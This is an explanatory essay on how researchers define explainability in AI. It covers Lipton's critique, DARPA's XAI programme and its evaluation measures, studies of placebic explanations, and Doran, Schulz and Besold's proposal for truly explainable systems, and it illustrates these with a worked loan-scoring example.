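# Competing definitions of explainability in AI

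## What do people disagree about when they call an AI system explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems clear to the people who build them, use them or are affected by them. Most of its work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. The field has many methods, but *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, still found no consensus on what constitutes an explanation.

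Machine learning produces a trained model, which is a mathematical function. A training procedure has adjusted the function's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit past cases. The function's inputs, called features, are facts about a case, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Its output is a category, a probability, or a yes-or-no answer.

Some of these functions are short enough to read, but others are too large or complex for anyone to follow. Deep neural networks, the family of models behind most current AI, have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, according to Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and today's large language models have many times more parameters. A neural network may also form its own intermediate features during training and combine them in non-linear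 ways, which is why Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, thought most users unlikely to be able to follow one. A linear model is simpler, since it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. As a rough guide, Lipton (2016) suggested in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that most people could work through a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim that anyone can contemplate a thousand at once. By that measure, a linear model with enough weights, or a decision tree with enough branches, is as hard to follow as a neural network.

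Secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. Doran and colleagues give the example of a firm that licenses its software but keeps its workings secret. A model that its developers understand easily may also be opaque to everyone else, so *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats opacity as relative to the person. Its working definition of a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but in which the mapping between them is unknown or excessively complex.

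### A refused loan

Suppose a bank builds a scoring model from its past lending records. The model uses four features, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 5 points. One applicant has a high income and a steady job, but she is behind on payments for an earlier debt, and her postcode is not on the bank's list of favoured areas.

| Feature | Points available | The applicant | Points scored |
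|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Steady job | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| No arrears | 2 | No | 0 |
| Postcode on the favoured list | 2 | No | 0 |
| Total | 7 | | 3 |

She scores 3, and the bank refuses her. Either clearing her arrears or living at a listed postcode would raise her score to 5 and get her the loan. Changing her income or her job would not help, because she already has all the points available for those.

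The same arithmetic can be used to find her minimal sufficient reason, a more technical notion that some researchers use. It means a smallest set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Hers consists of the arrears and the unlisted postcode, which together limit any applicant to 3 points. Neither is enough alone. For example, someone in arrears with a high income, a steady job and a listed postcode still reaches 5.

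Lenders do use scorecards like this one, and Lipton's references include an introduction to them from Fair Isaac Corporation, the company behind the American FICO credit score. This one is very simple. Approval takes all three of the two-point items, or any two of them plus a steady job. Yet it is far from obvious what explanation the bank owes the applicant. It could send her the table, tell her to clear her arrears, mention the postcode as well, or write a few general lines about prudent lending. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences, says that "why" questions call for contrastive answers, which compare what happened with what might have happened instead. On that view, she is asking why the bank refused her *rather than* approving her, and she would have to work that out from the table herself.

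### The vocabulary

An explanation is an account meant to make a decision or a model's workings clear. People disagree about what else it must do, and the dictionary definition reflects part of that disagreement. Doran and colleagues found no entry for "explainable" in the Oxford English Dictionary. The entry for "explanation" covered both a statement that makes something clear and a reason or justification for an action or belief.

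A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans and tells a loan applicant that her savings are too small for the amount she requested. That may be a good reason to refuse her, but if the model has no input for savings, the reason played no part in the refusal. Some researchers explicitly aim for justification. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) generated texts for users without machine learning expertise, and in their experiment the texts helped people correctly decide whether predictions were accurate.

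The savings letter also illustrates a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wanted researchers to make. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The letter is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that other researchers used names such as fidelity, accountability and descriptive accuracy for roughly the same idea as faithfulness. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of about 350 articles, define faithfulness more narrowly as a method's ability to pick out the truly relevant features.

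A transparent model is one whose own rules or weights a person can read and follow. The bank's table is transparent to anyone who has a copy. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method or later step applied to a model after training. An auditor without the table could submit made-up applications, see which succeed, and report that changing the postcode turns this refusal into an approval. The report would be correct, but the auditor still would not know the points, because a table that awarded 3, 2, 3 and 3 points with a pass mark of 8 would decide every possible application the same way as the bank's.

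Explainability is, loosely, a system's capacity to be explained or to explain itself, but each author who defines it does so differently. Interpretability usually means how far a person can follow the model itself. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs and decisions, regardless of its inner workings, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model, internals included. These majorities hardly amount to a convention. Jacovi and Goldberg deliberately use the two words interchangeably, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call this a misuse that hinders the field from finding common ground.

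### Lipton's complaint and three definitions

Discussions of this disagreement usually start with Lipton's paper for a 2016 workshop on human interpretability. He complained that the term interpretability "holds no agreed upon meaning", even though machine learning conferences kept publishing papers that used it as if it were a mathematical term.

Lipton argued that people wanted interpretability for different reasons, and that these reasons called for different things. Many papers gave trust as their motive. If trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is enough, and interpretation adds nothing. But a model can be accurate on past records and dangerous in use, so trusting it to be safe takes more than a good test score. Lipton cites a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk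 to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

Lipton also found two incompatible ideas of what makes something interpretable. Under the first, a person can see how the model works. Under the second, the model comes with useful information about its predictions, such as a verbal explanation or a comparison with similar cases, even if its mechanism stays hidden. Humans, for example, meet only the second standard, because they can explain their decisions in words but nobody can read the brain process that produced them. Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability choose a specific definition and show that the model or method meets it.

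Three influential attempts to define explainability date from 2016 to 2019. DARPA, the American military's research agency, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* in 2016. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) restated the programme's aim, which was roughly to create systems that end users can understand and trust to the right degree. Doran and colleagues, responding directly to Lipton in 2017, called a system comprehensible if it outputs words or images from which users must build the explanation themselves. They reserved "truly explainable" for systems that use automated reasoning to produce the complete line of reasoning. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quoted Gunning's wording, judged it incomplete, and defined explainability relative to the explanation's audience and that audience's knowledge and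 aims.

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Vilone and Longo's 2020 review lists about three dozen notions that researchers had associated with explainability, including "cognitive relief" and "reversibility". *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) still describes the terminology as inconsistent, with some researchers separating interpretability from explainability and others treating the distinction as secondary.

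### Where the definitions part

Much of the disagreement is about who has to produce the explanation, whom it must satisfy, and whether it must be faithful, not only about terminology.

One disagreement is over whether the system or its user has to work out the explanation. If the bank sends the applicant its table, she has to work out that she is 2 points short and that either missing item would close the gap. If the software prints that conclusion for her, the system has produced the explanation. Doran and colleagues care about this difference because people with different background knowledge can draw different explanations from the same material. One applicant might conclude from the table that the bank refused her over her debts, while another with identical scores might conclude that it refused her over where she lives. The arithmetic doesn't support either reading over the other.

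Some systems do produce accounts of their own working. As Gunning and Aha recall, early AI programs mostly worked by logical inference and could supply a reasoning trace, a record of the inference steps they had carried out. Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It looks like a reasoning trace, but the model generates it as text rather than recording its steps, so researchers have to test whether it describes what produced the answer.

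An explanation that serves one reader may be useless to another. A developer looking for an error in the loan model wants the points. A regulator may care only about the postcode list, which could stand in for race or class. The applicant wants to know what she can change, and she can pay off a debt more easily than she can move house. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told bidders for its programme that the user would be an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning, and that explanations need not be tailored to the user's expertise. A loan officer fits that description, but the applicant probably does not. A definition built around the officer could therefore count the system as explainable even if the applicant doesn't understand its decision.

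The intended reader also affects how faithful an explanation is. Vilone and Longo report an older distinction between trace-based explanations, which accurately reflect a model's reasoning and suit system designers, and reconstructive explanations, which tell end users a story about the features that contributed to the result. In their example, the reconstructive explanation is that a model identified a bird by its colour. This leaves out the picture's background, which the model may also have processed without any effect on the answer.

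Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a plausible account that misrepresents a model's reasoning still counts as an explanation. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, describes the strategy in words. Those words may sound plausible without accurately describing the first model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst outcome when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is typically necessary but rarely sufficient, with an exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

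People can disagree about an explanation even when it is true. If a bank tells a loan applicant only that she was in arrears, it has given a real reason for the refusal, and she can act on it. But she won't learn that someone with the same income, job and arrears who lived a few streets away could have been approved.

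## What did Gunning and DARPA mean by explainable AI?

David Gunning managed DARPA's XAI programme, which began in May 2017 and paid eleven teams to build explainable systems. A twelfth team worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The programme produced two statements that differ in meaning, and people treat both as its account of explainable AI.

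In its 2016 call, DARPA sought machine learning techniques that, together with good ways of presenting explanations, would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In 2019, Gunning and Aha defined explainable AI systems as able to give a human user their rationale, show their strengths and weaknesses, and help the user anticipate what they will do.

The goal concerns the user, while the definition is mostly about what the system can do. Suppose a bank's software gives a loan officer its reasons for every refusal, warns her about the kinds of applicant it judges badly, and tells her how it would treat new cases. She understands all this but is busy, so she follows every recommendation. The software meets the definition, but the goal has not been met. If the officer instead has only a record of past errors, she may learn that the software is unreliable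 for self-employed applicants and check those cases herself, and so trust it appropriately without knowing anything about its rationale.

Researchers often quote the goal as if it were the definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did this with a sentence that resembles one under the heading "Goal" in Gunning's November 2017 slides.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey quotes DARPA's goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, omitting the word "appropriately", although he belonged to the programme's own psychology team. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) names increasing trust in AI as one of the field's goals, which is very different from DARPA's original goal. Under DARPA's wording, explanations would succeed if they led users to lose trust in a system that is often wrong. DARPA also told bidders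 that an explanation need not persuade the user that it is correct, only provide an understandable rationale for the decision.

### Three technical strategies

DARPA expected accuracy and explainability to conflict. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that puts deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. They call the graph notional, so it does not plot measurements. The programme therefore funded techniques at many points along this trade-off. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense, in *XAI*, still described the aim as a portfolio of methods for future developers to choose from.

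DARPA's call described three strategies for producing such methods. One, which it called deep explanation, was to change or add to a deep neural network to make it easier to explain. For example, a team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons became active, its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Another option was to train a second network to write explanations, much as existing networks wrote captions for photographs. DARPA accepted that this second network might never identify the features the original network had used.

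Developers of interpretable models avoid the problem by training a more structured model from the start. Gunning and Aha's examples include Bayesian rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules learned from data, and models of causal relationships.

The remaining strategy, model induction, is to experiment on any trained model and infer a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. CAMEL, a system from a team led by Charles River Analytics, is a variant that also looks inside the model. It searches a trained network for concepts that a user would recognise, adds or removes those concepts to see how the network's behaviour changes, and builds a causal model from the results. It then turns the causal model into a narrative for the user.

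All three strategies qualify because neither the goal nor the definition restricts where an explanation comes from. A readable rule list and an approximate account of an unreadable network can both give the user a rationale, a sense of the system's weaknesses and a way to predict its behaviour. DARPA's call even suggested that model induction might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Gunning's slides for bidders describe an explanation as something that "justifies" a recommendation. A justification need not describe what produced the decision, so the programme's wording allows explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

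The part of the definition about future behaviour rules out many false accounts. If the bank's software wrongly attributes a refusal to small savings, the officer will expect larger savings to change the result, and she will find out that she is wrong as soon as she tries it. But prediction can't expose every false account. The scoring table with 3, 2, 3 and 3 points and a pass mark of 8 gives the same decision as the bank's real table on every application, so an officer who believed in the wrong table would still predict every decision correctly.

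### From explanation to trust

The programme's psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, drew up a model of what an explanation is supposed to do. In this model, an explanation leads a user to revise her mental model, which is her picture of how the system works. A better mental model helps her and the system perform their task together. She may begin with too much or too little trust, but as she learns, she develops appropriate trust and uses the system where it is reliable.

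Each step is a hypothesis that may be false. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that the system's recommendations and the user's mental model may improve or reduce her performance, and that the resulting trust may be appropriate or inappropriate. The evaluators therefore planned to measure each step separately.

| Measure | What evaluators examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria chosen in advance | Does it identify the items that cost the applicant points? |
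| Satisfaction | The user's rating of the explanation's completeness, usefulness and accuracy | Does the officer find it clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict it in new situations | Can she predict the decision on an unseen application? |
| Task performance | How well the user does the job that the system supports | Does she make better lending decisions? |
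| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the system and when not to | Does she overrule it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right? |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to collect because it takes only a questionnaire. In the psychology team's model, however, satisfaction is a reaction to the explanation rather than a step toward understanding, so a user can be satisfied without having learned anything.

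Gunning and Aha admit that automatic measures of explainability would be convenient, but they insist that evaluators must judge an explanation by how it helps people. DARPA's call allowed developers to run automated checks often, get feedback from online workers perhaps monthly, and run more demanding human experiments about once a year. Developers could use the automated checks while building a system, but the experiments with people were the real test. In a 2019 review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues on the psychology team added that evaluators should measure how well the person and the machine perform together, since testing only one of them isn't enough.

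The evaluation plan had four experimental conditions:

- Users work with the explainable system, but it gives no explanations.
- Users receive an explanation of every recommendation, decision or action.
- Users receive partial explanations, with some features removed.
- Users work with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing users who get no explanations with users who get full ones shows what the explanations contribute. The partial condition shows which features of the explanations matter. The evaluation also includes a state-of-the-art system that is not explainable, because developers may have given up accuracy to make their model explainable. If users do better with the unexplainable system, the explanations did not help enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

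The plan had no condition in which users received an explanation with no information. The closest was a partial explanation, which still gave users some true information about the system. Without an empty explanation for comparison, evaluators can't tell whether users responded to the content or simply to being given a reason. This matters most for satisfaction and for ratings of trust.

### Results from the programme's teams

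Gunning and Aha's 2019 article includes some early results. A team at SRI International reported that explanations substantially improved users' performance in initial studies. At Rutgers University, researchers explained a model by selecting the training examples that best represented its inferences. These examples helped people reason more accurately about how the model classified unfamiliar images and judge how far to trust its predictions on familiar ones. The article gives no figures for these results. Gunning managed the programme, and Aha led its evaluation team.

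CAMEL's final user study is a better test of the definition. According to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants played a custom game within StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and could call on AI helpers that had learned to play by trial and error. The researchers assessed each participant's performance and mental model when playing alone, when playing with the AI before any explanation, and when playing with it after receiving CAMEL's explanations. Participants chose when to use the AI, so they had good reason to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

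The explanations improved participants' mental models of the AI and their performance with it. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone caused the gains. They also found that participants started with "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI, and that those with better mental models worked better with it. The psychology team's model predicts these results, though the study covered only one system in one game. The people who built CAMEL also ran the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

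Users who understand an AI system better may not always make better decisions with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither users' opinions nor tests of their mental models reliably predict how well explanations help a human-AI team. Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring the team's performance directly.

### When people like explanations that don't help

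Psychologists already knew that people comply with a request more readily when it comes with a reason, even one that contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked whether people react to software in the same way. They used the term "placebic" for something that looked like an explanation but gave the user no information. In a laboratory study with a prototype that recommended food, 30 people received real explanations, placebic ones or none. They concluded that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones. However, with only 30 people across three groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

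Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger experiment that measured performance as well as opinion. They recruited 189 people in the United States and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants had to choose the ages at which people should claim Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the largest total payout. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. One group also received explanations with useful information, another received placebic explanations, and the last received none. Everyone then took a test on ten new cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

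People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors on the test and earned larger bonuses than people given placebic ones. The placebic group did no better on either measure than the group without explanations. Participants rated the useful and placebic explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction questionnaire alone would have missed the difference.

The benefit of the useful explanations was fairly small. Which group people were in accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in their errors. Compared with people given no explanation, those given useful ones did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on bonuses but not on errors. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the correct answers came from a pension calculator, not a machine learning model. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people rate explanations, but weaker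 evidence about whether explanations help people understand a neural network. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers argue that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

An explanation can also make people's decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. The software used popular explanation methods to highlight passages in the candidate documents. Most participants who saw the highlights believed they were helpful, and the highlights made participants more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse. This is more troubling than the placebic result because people actually use these methods to explain machine learning models.

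Unhelpful explanations do not always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge, with an AI's help, whether songs were winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who received what the researchers called bogus explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those who received none, and people generally preferred their own intuitions. This may be because far more people already have opinions about pop songs than about pension rules. Shymanski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust only when participants thought a person had written them.

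People can also trust a system too little because of its explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants an image classifier and explanations of its individual decisions. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed. A developer could restore their trust with explanations that look more sensible. If the classifier really does rely on strange features, those explanations would be unfaithful, but they might still bring users' trust closer to the level its accuracy warrants.

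### Appropriate trust

Defenders of DARPA's goal can accept almost all of these results. The goal was for people to trust a system *appropriately*, which means relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more trusting doesn't achieve this.

For example, suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse applicants, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Whenever she rejects a recommendation, she makes the opposite decision. The following invented figures show how she can trust the recommendations more without making better decisions.

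| What the officer receives | Right recommendations she accepts | Wrong recommendations she accepts | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| A persuasive explanation | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| An informative explanation | 78 | 4 | 82 | 94 |

With the persuasive explanation, she accepts every recommendation but makes no more correct decisions than she did without an explanation. With the informative one, she accepts only two more recommendations than she did without an explanation, but makes 14 more correct decisions. Anyone who measured trust by counting acceptances would choose the persuasive explanation, even though it doesn't improve her decisions.

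The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against evaluations that rely on questionnaires than against DARPA's goal. The programme's list of measures included task performance and appropriate reliance, and the Social Security experiment shows that a performance test can detect an empty explanation that users like. Satisfaction scores alone provide very little support for a developer's claim to have met DARPA's goal.

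However, this defence depends mostly on the word "appropriately", and evaluators can't judge whether trust is appropriate unless they know which of the system's outputs were right. That is easy to check in a video game or a pension calculation. A bank can see which of its borrowers repay, but it usually doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. For those applicants, nobody can say with confidence whether the officer was right to trust the software.

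## What did Doran, Schulz and Besold mean by a truly explainable system?

For Doran and colleagues, a truly explainable system uses automated reasoning to produce the finished explanation, a line of reasoning that leads from input features people can understand to the decision. They were more concerned with who does the reasoning than DARPA, whose wording allows an explanation to come from any source as long as it helps the user.

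Their 2017 paper proposes a classification and a design, but it doesn't report a working system. It grew out of a seminar on neural-symbolic computing at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Researchers in this field combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to named concepts. Doran and colleagues wanted the symbolic part to produce the explanations.

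### Counting words in conference papers

Before classifying systems, Doran and colleagues measured how often different research communities wrote about explanation. They searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science for "explain" or "explanation", for "interpret", and for the fragment "compreh". They then adjusted the counts to compare conferences and years. Cognitive scientists used "explain" and "explanation" far more than the others, and the remaining terms followed a similar pattern.

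They also made word clouds of the words that appeared unusually often within a 20-word window around these terms. These words included "features" and "examples" in the language processing papers, and "methods" and "algorithms" in the neural network papers. The computer vision papers mixed both kinds. Doran and colleagues inferred that researchers sometimes wanted to examine a system's mechanism and sometimes to relate an output to a particular input.

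This evidence is weak. A search for "compreh" also finds "comprehensive experiments" and "reading comprehension", a standard task in language processing, and a search for "explain" finds "we explain our notation below". Cognitive scientists study the human mind, so they often have reasons to write about explanation that are unrelated to machines. Word clouds show which words appear close together, but not what anyone claimed about them. The paper also describes its data inconsistently, referring to paper titles in the abstract and proceedings in the body. The counts do suggest that the fields discuss explanation differently, but the case for a new type of system has to rest on argument.

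### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

Doran and colleagues sorted existing systems by what they give the user.

| Type of system | What the user gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | An output, with no indication of how or why the system produced it | Licensed software with secret workings |
| Interpretable | Access to the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs, in a form she can study and understand | Regression models, decision trees |
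| Comprehensible | Words or images alongside the output, which she must connect to the decision herself | Pictures of what parts of a neural network respond to |

Doran, Schulz and Besold treat interpretable and comprehensible systems as separate improvements on opaque ones, although Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe comprehensible systems as going beyond interpretable ones. A system can output helpful words while its workings stay hidden. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, call this a "communicating black box". For example, a bank that publishes its scoring table has an interpretable system. If it keeps the table secret but its software prints "arrears, postcode" next to a refusal, the system is comprehensible.

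Comprehensibility comes in degrees, because some words are easier to connect to a decision than others. It also depends on the user, since some users accept a loose connection between a label and an output, while others want to see strict assumptions.

Doran and colleagues compare these systems to a doctor. Most patients see a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When she talks to a patient, she is much like a comprehensible system, mentioning a few important findings without explaining how the tests work. With other doctors, she is more like an interpretable system, because she can trace the technical route from the symptoms and results to the diagnosis, and they can check whether the evidence supports it. Since patients and other doctors need different things from her, Doran and colleagues want research on both kinds of system to continue.

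They also say that an explanation needn't be complete. A doctor might build on a patient's partly mistaken ideas about an illness, or leave out a worrying detail that makes no difference to the treatment. This concession is surprising because elsewhere they ask for explanations that express the machine's rationale. An explanation that builds on a patient's misconceptions may help the patient, but it could easily be unfaithful.

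### The argument against leaving explanation to users

Doran and colleagues argue that interpretable and comprehensible systems enable explanations but don't provide them. A regression model has weights and an image classifier may output labels, but someone still has to use these to explain the decision. They say that even the rules in a decision tree show only how the system reached its decision, not why. They call it dangerous to leave the explaining to users, whose explanations may differ.

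One use of AI that worries Doran, Schulz and Besold is predicting when employees will quit. Suppose a company's software flags an employee as likely to leave and prints "recent training course" and "long commute". A manager who thinks training helps people find better jobs elsewhere will blame the course, while one who drives two hours to work will blame the commute. The company might cut its training budget or let people work from home, depending on which manager it asks, and the labels don't show whether either manager is right about why the software flagged the employee.

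This danger is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment showing that users disagree in this way or make worse decisions as a result. Disagreement can also be useful. If the managers compare their explanations, they will find that they can't answer the question from the labels alone, whereas a single explanation from the software might give them false confidence.

Doran and colleagues also call it fortunate that current systems leave users to judge whether a recommendation is safe, ethical and fair, since a person can then stop a bad one. But this is a reason to take their worry about explanation seriously, because a manager who wrongly thinks that the software relied on the commute won't ask whether it relied on something unfair.

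### The reasoning engine

Doran, Schulz and Besold proposed adding a knowledge base and a reasoning engine to a comprehensible system. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the concepts in a domain. The reasoning engine is a program that draws logical conclusions from the knowledge base and the system's labels.

Their example is an image of a factory. In an ordinary comprehensible system, the model outputs labels for the objects in the image, and the user realises from her own experience that these objects often appear together in factories. The paper only sketches how the engine would take over this step, so the labels and rules below are invented:

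1. The model classifies the image as a factory and outputs the labels "lathe", "conveyor belt" and "worker".
2. The knowledge base contains the facts that lathes and conveyor belts are industrial machinery, and a rule that any place with industrial machinery and workers is a factory.
3. The engine deduces that the image shows a factory, and prints the steps as the explanation.

Every user now receives the same line of reasoning, but it still depends on background knowledge supplied by whoever wrote the knowledge base. Another writer might define a factory by what it makes, and the engine would then need different labels and give a different explanation. The main advantage is that the assumptions are written down, so a user who disagrees with one can point to it.

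### A valid deduction can be a false explanation

The engine uses only the labels and the knowledge base, not the calculations that produced the classification. It would therefore give the same explanation for any two models with the same labels and output, even if they worked differently.

Image classifiers often rely on clues that nobody would think to put in a knowledge base. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, mention a model that recognised horses by a watermark from the source of the photographs. If someone added a reasoning engine to this model, along with a component that labels manes and hooves, the engine could validly deduce from those labels that a photograph shows a horse. The labels and the conclusion might be correct, but the model would still have relied on the watermark.

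The engine's output gives a reason to call the animal a horse, but the user wanted to know why the *model* called it a horse. The dictionary entry that Doran and colleagues quote covers both, because it counts a justification as an explanation. But their stated aim is a line of reasoning that explains "the decision making process of a model", and their design doesn't provide this.

The same problem could arise at the bank. Suppose its software outputs "arrears" and "unlisted postcode" for the refused applicant. The bank's credit experts have written a rule that people in arrears are bad risks, but none about postcodes. The engine will explain the refusal by her arrears alone. This explanation is wrong, because arrears alone don't lead to a refusal, and it hides the part of the decision that a regulator would most want to see. Experts who write down reasons for refusing loans are unlikely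 to include ones that would embarrass the bank.

Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, which builds on Doran's definitions. They point out that nothing connects the knowledge base to the black box, so the explanation gives what the model should have learned instead of what it did learn. They still think the design can help find errors. If the labels imply a factory and the model outputs "kitchen", a developer knows something has gone wrong. But this check would miss the horse classifier, which gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

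One possible repair is to let the engine make the decision. It would use only the model's labels and ignore the model's classification, so the printed reasoning would be the reasoning that produced the output. Expert systems worked in much this way decades earlier. The system might become less accurate, since it would lose any useful information that the labels left out. It also couldn't explain why the model detected those labels.

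Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023), in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, describe a related approach to predicting strokes from ultrasound images of arteries. It combines statistical and symbolic learning to produce a set of arguments, which generate the prediction. The system can then present the reasons for its prediction and show why they outweigh the reasons against it. Other researchers apply automated reasoning to the model's mathematics, which avoids the need for labels.

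Bennetot and colleagues preferred to build the knowledge base from the model itself, and proposed doing this for an image-captioning system. Their method would first find words that the model uses in similar contexts, such as "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior". If many training photographs of older people include park benches, the model may write "senior" whenever it detects a bench. Further training would push the model to give all four words equal probability when the person is masked out, and to give one of them a high probability when the person is visible.

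This might well reduce the model's reliance on benches, but Bennetot and colleagues gave no experimental results. Their sample explanation is also disappointing. It states that the system has recognised a person, that a person can be any of the four, and that the system has high confidence in "man", but it doesn't identify anything in the image that led the model to that choice.

### How far this differs from DARPA's definition

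Doran, Schulz and Besold's definition is closer to DARPA's than it first appears. Both require explanations that people can understand, and the wording of both allows justifications. They differ mainly in who has to do the reasoning.

A system that highlights parts of an image would do well by DARPA's standard if experiments showed that the highlights help users predict its behaviour and rely on it appropriately. Doran and colleagues would still call it merely comprehensible, because users have to work out what the highlights mean. They don't propose any test with people, so a system that prints a complete deduction could be truly explainable even if nobody had checked whether the deduction helped users.

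Prentzas and colleagues cite Doran's account of truly explainable AI, but their own definition requires explanations from which humans can formulate a line of reasoning. Doran and colleagues wanted the system to formulate that reasoning itself.

### From deduction to concept induction

Doran also helped with an early attempt to put the idea into practice, *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017). The paper used concept induction, which works in the opposite direction from the factory example. A program receives some images that belong to a category and some that don't, then searches a knowledge base for descriptions that fit only the images in the category.

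They gave the program three images of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor warehouses, with a list of the objects in each. The knowledge base was an existing hierarchy of about 25,000 terms. The program returned ten descriptions of the outdoor images, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains no ceiling". Each of these three fits all the outdoor images and none of the indoor ones, so logic alone can't determine which one a classifier used. Doran and colleagues had worried that different users would explain the same decision differently, and this program produced ten explanations by itself.

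Sarker and colleagues used the categories that came with the images in place of a neural network's output, and human annotations in place of its labels, so the experiment involved no classifier. They presented it only as a first test of feasibility. It also showed how much the explanations depended on the program's inputs. In another test, the program described market scenes as containing a "sentient agent", but one of the warehouse images also contained a man driving a forklift, whom the annotations had left out.

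### Labelling individual neurons

Later researchers applied concept induction to the neurons inside real networks. Neurons are small units that each produce a number, called an activation, in response to an image. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tried to label the 64 neurons in a late layer of a network that classified scenes such as kitchens and streets.

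For each neuron, they collected the images that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20 per cent. The program then searched a hierarchy of about 2 million concepts from Wikipedia for a description that separated the two groups. It scored each description by its coverage:

coverage = (high-activation images that fit + low-activation images that don't fit) ÷ all images in both groups

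A perfect description scores 1, but a label can score well on these images and fail on others. The label "fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990 for one neuron, but fewer than 6 per cent of new images of fire hydrants activated it. The researchers therefore accepted a label only if at least 80 per cent of new images of the concept activated the neuron. The label "crosswalk" passed, with 165 out of 186 images activating its neuron.

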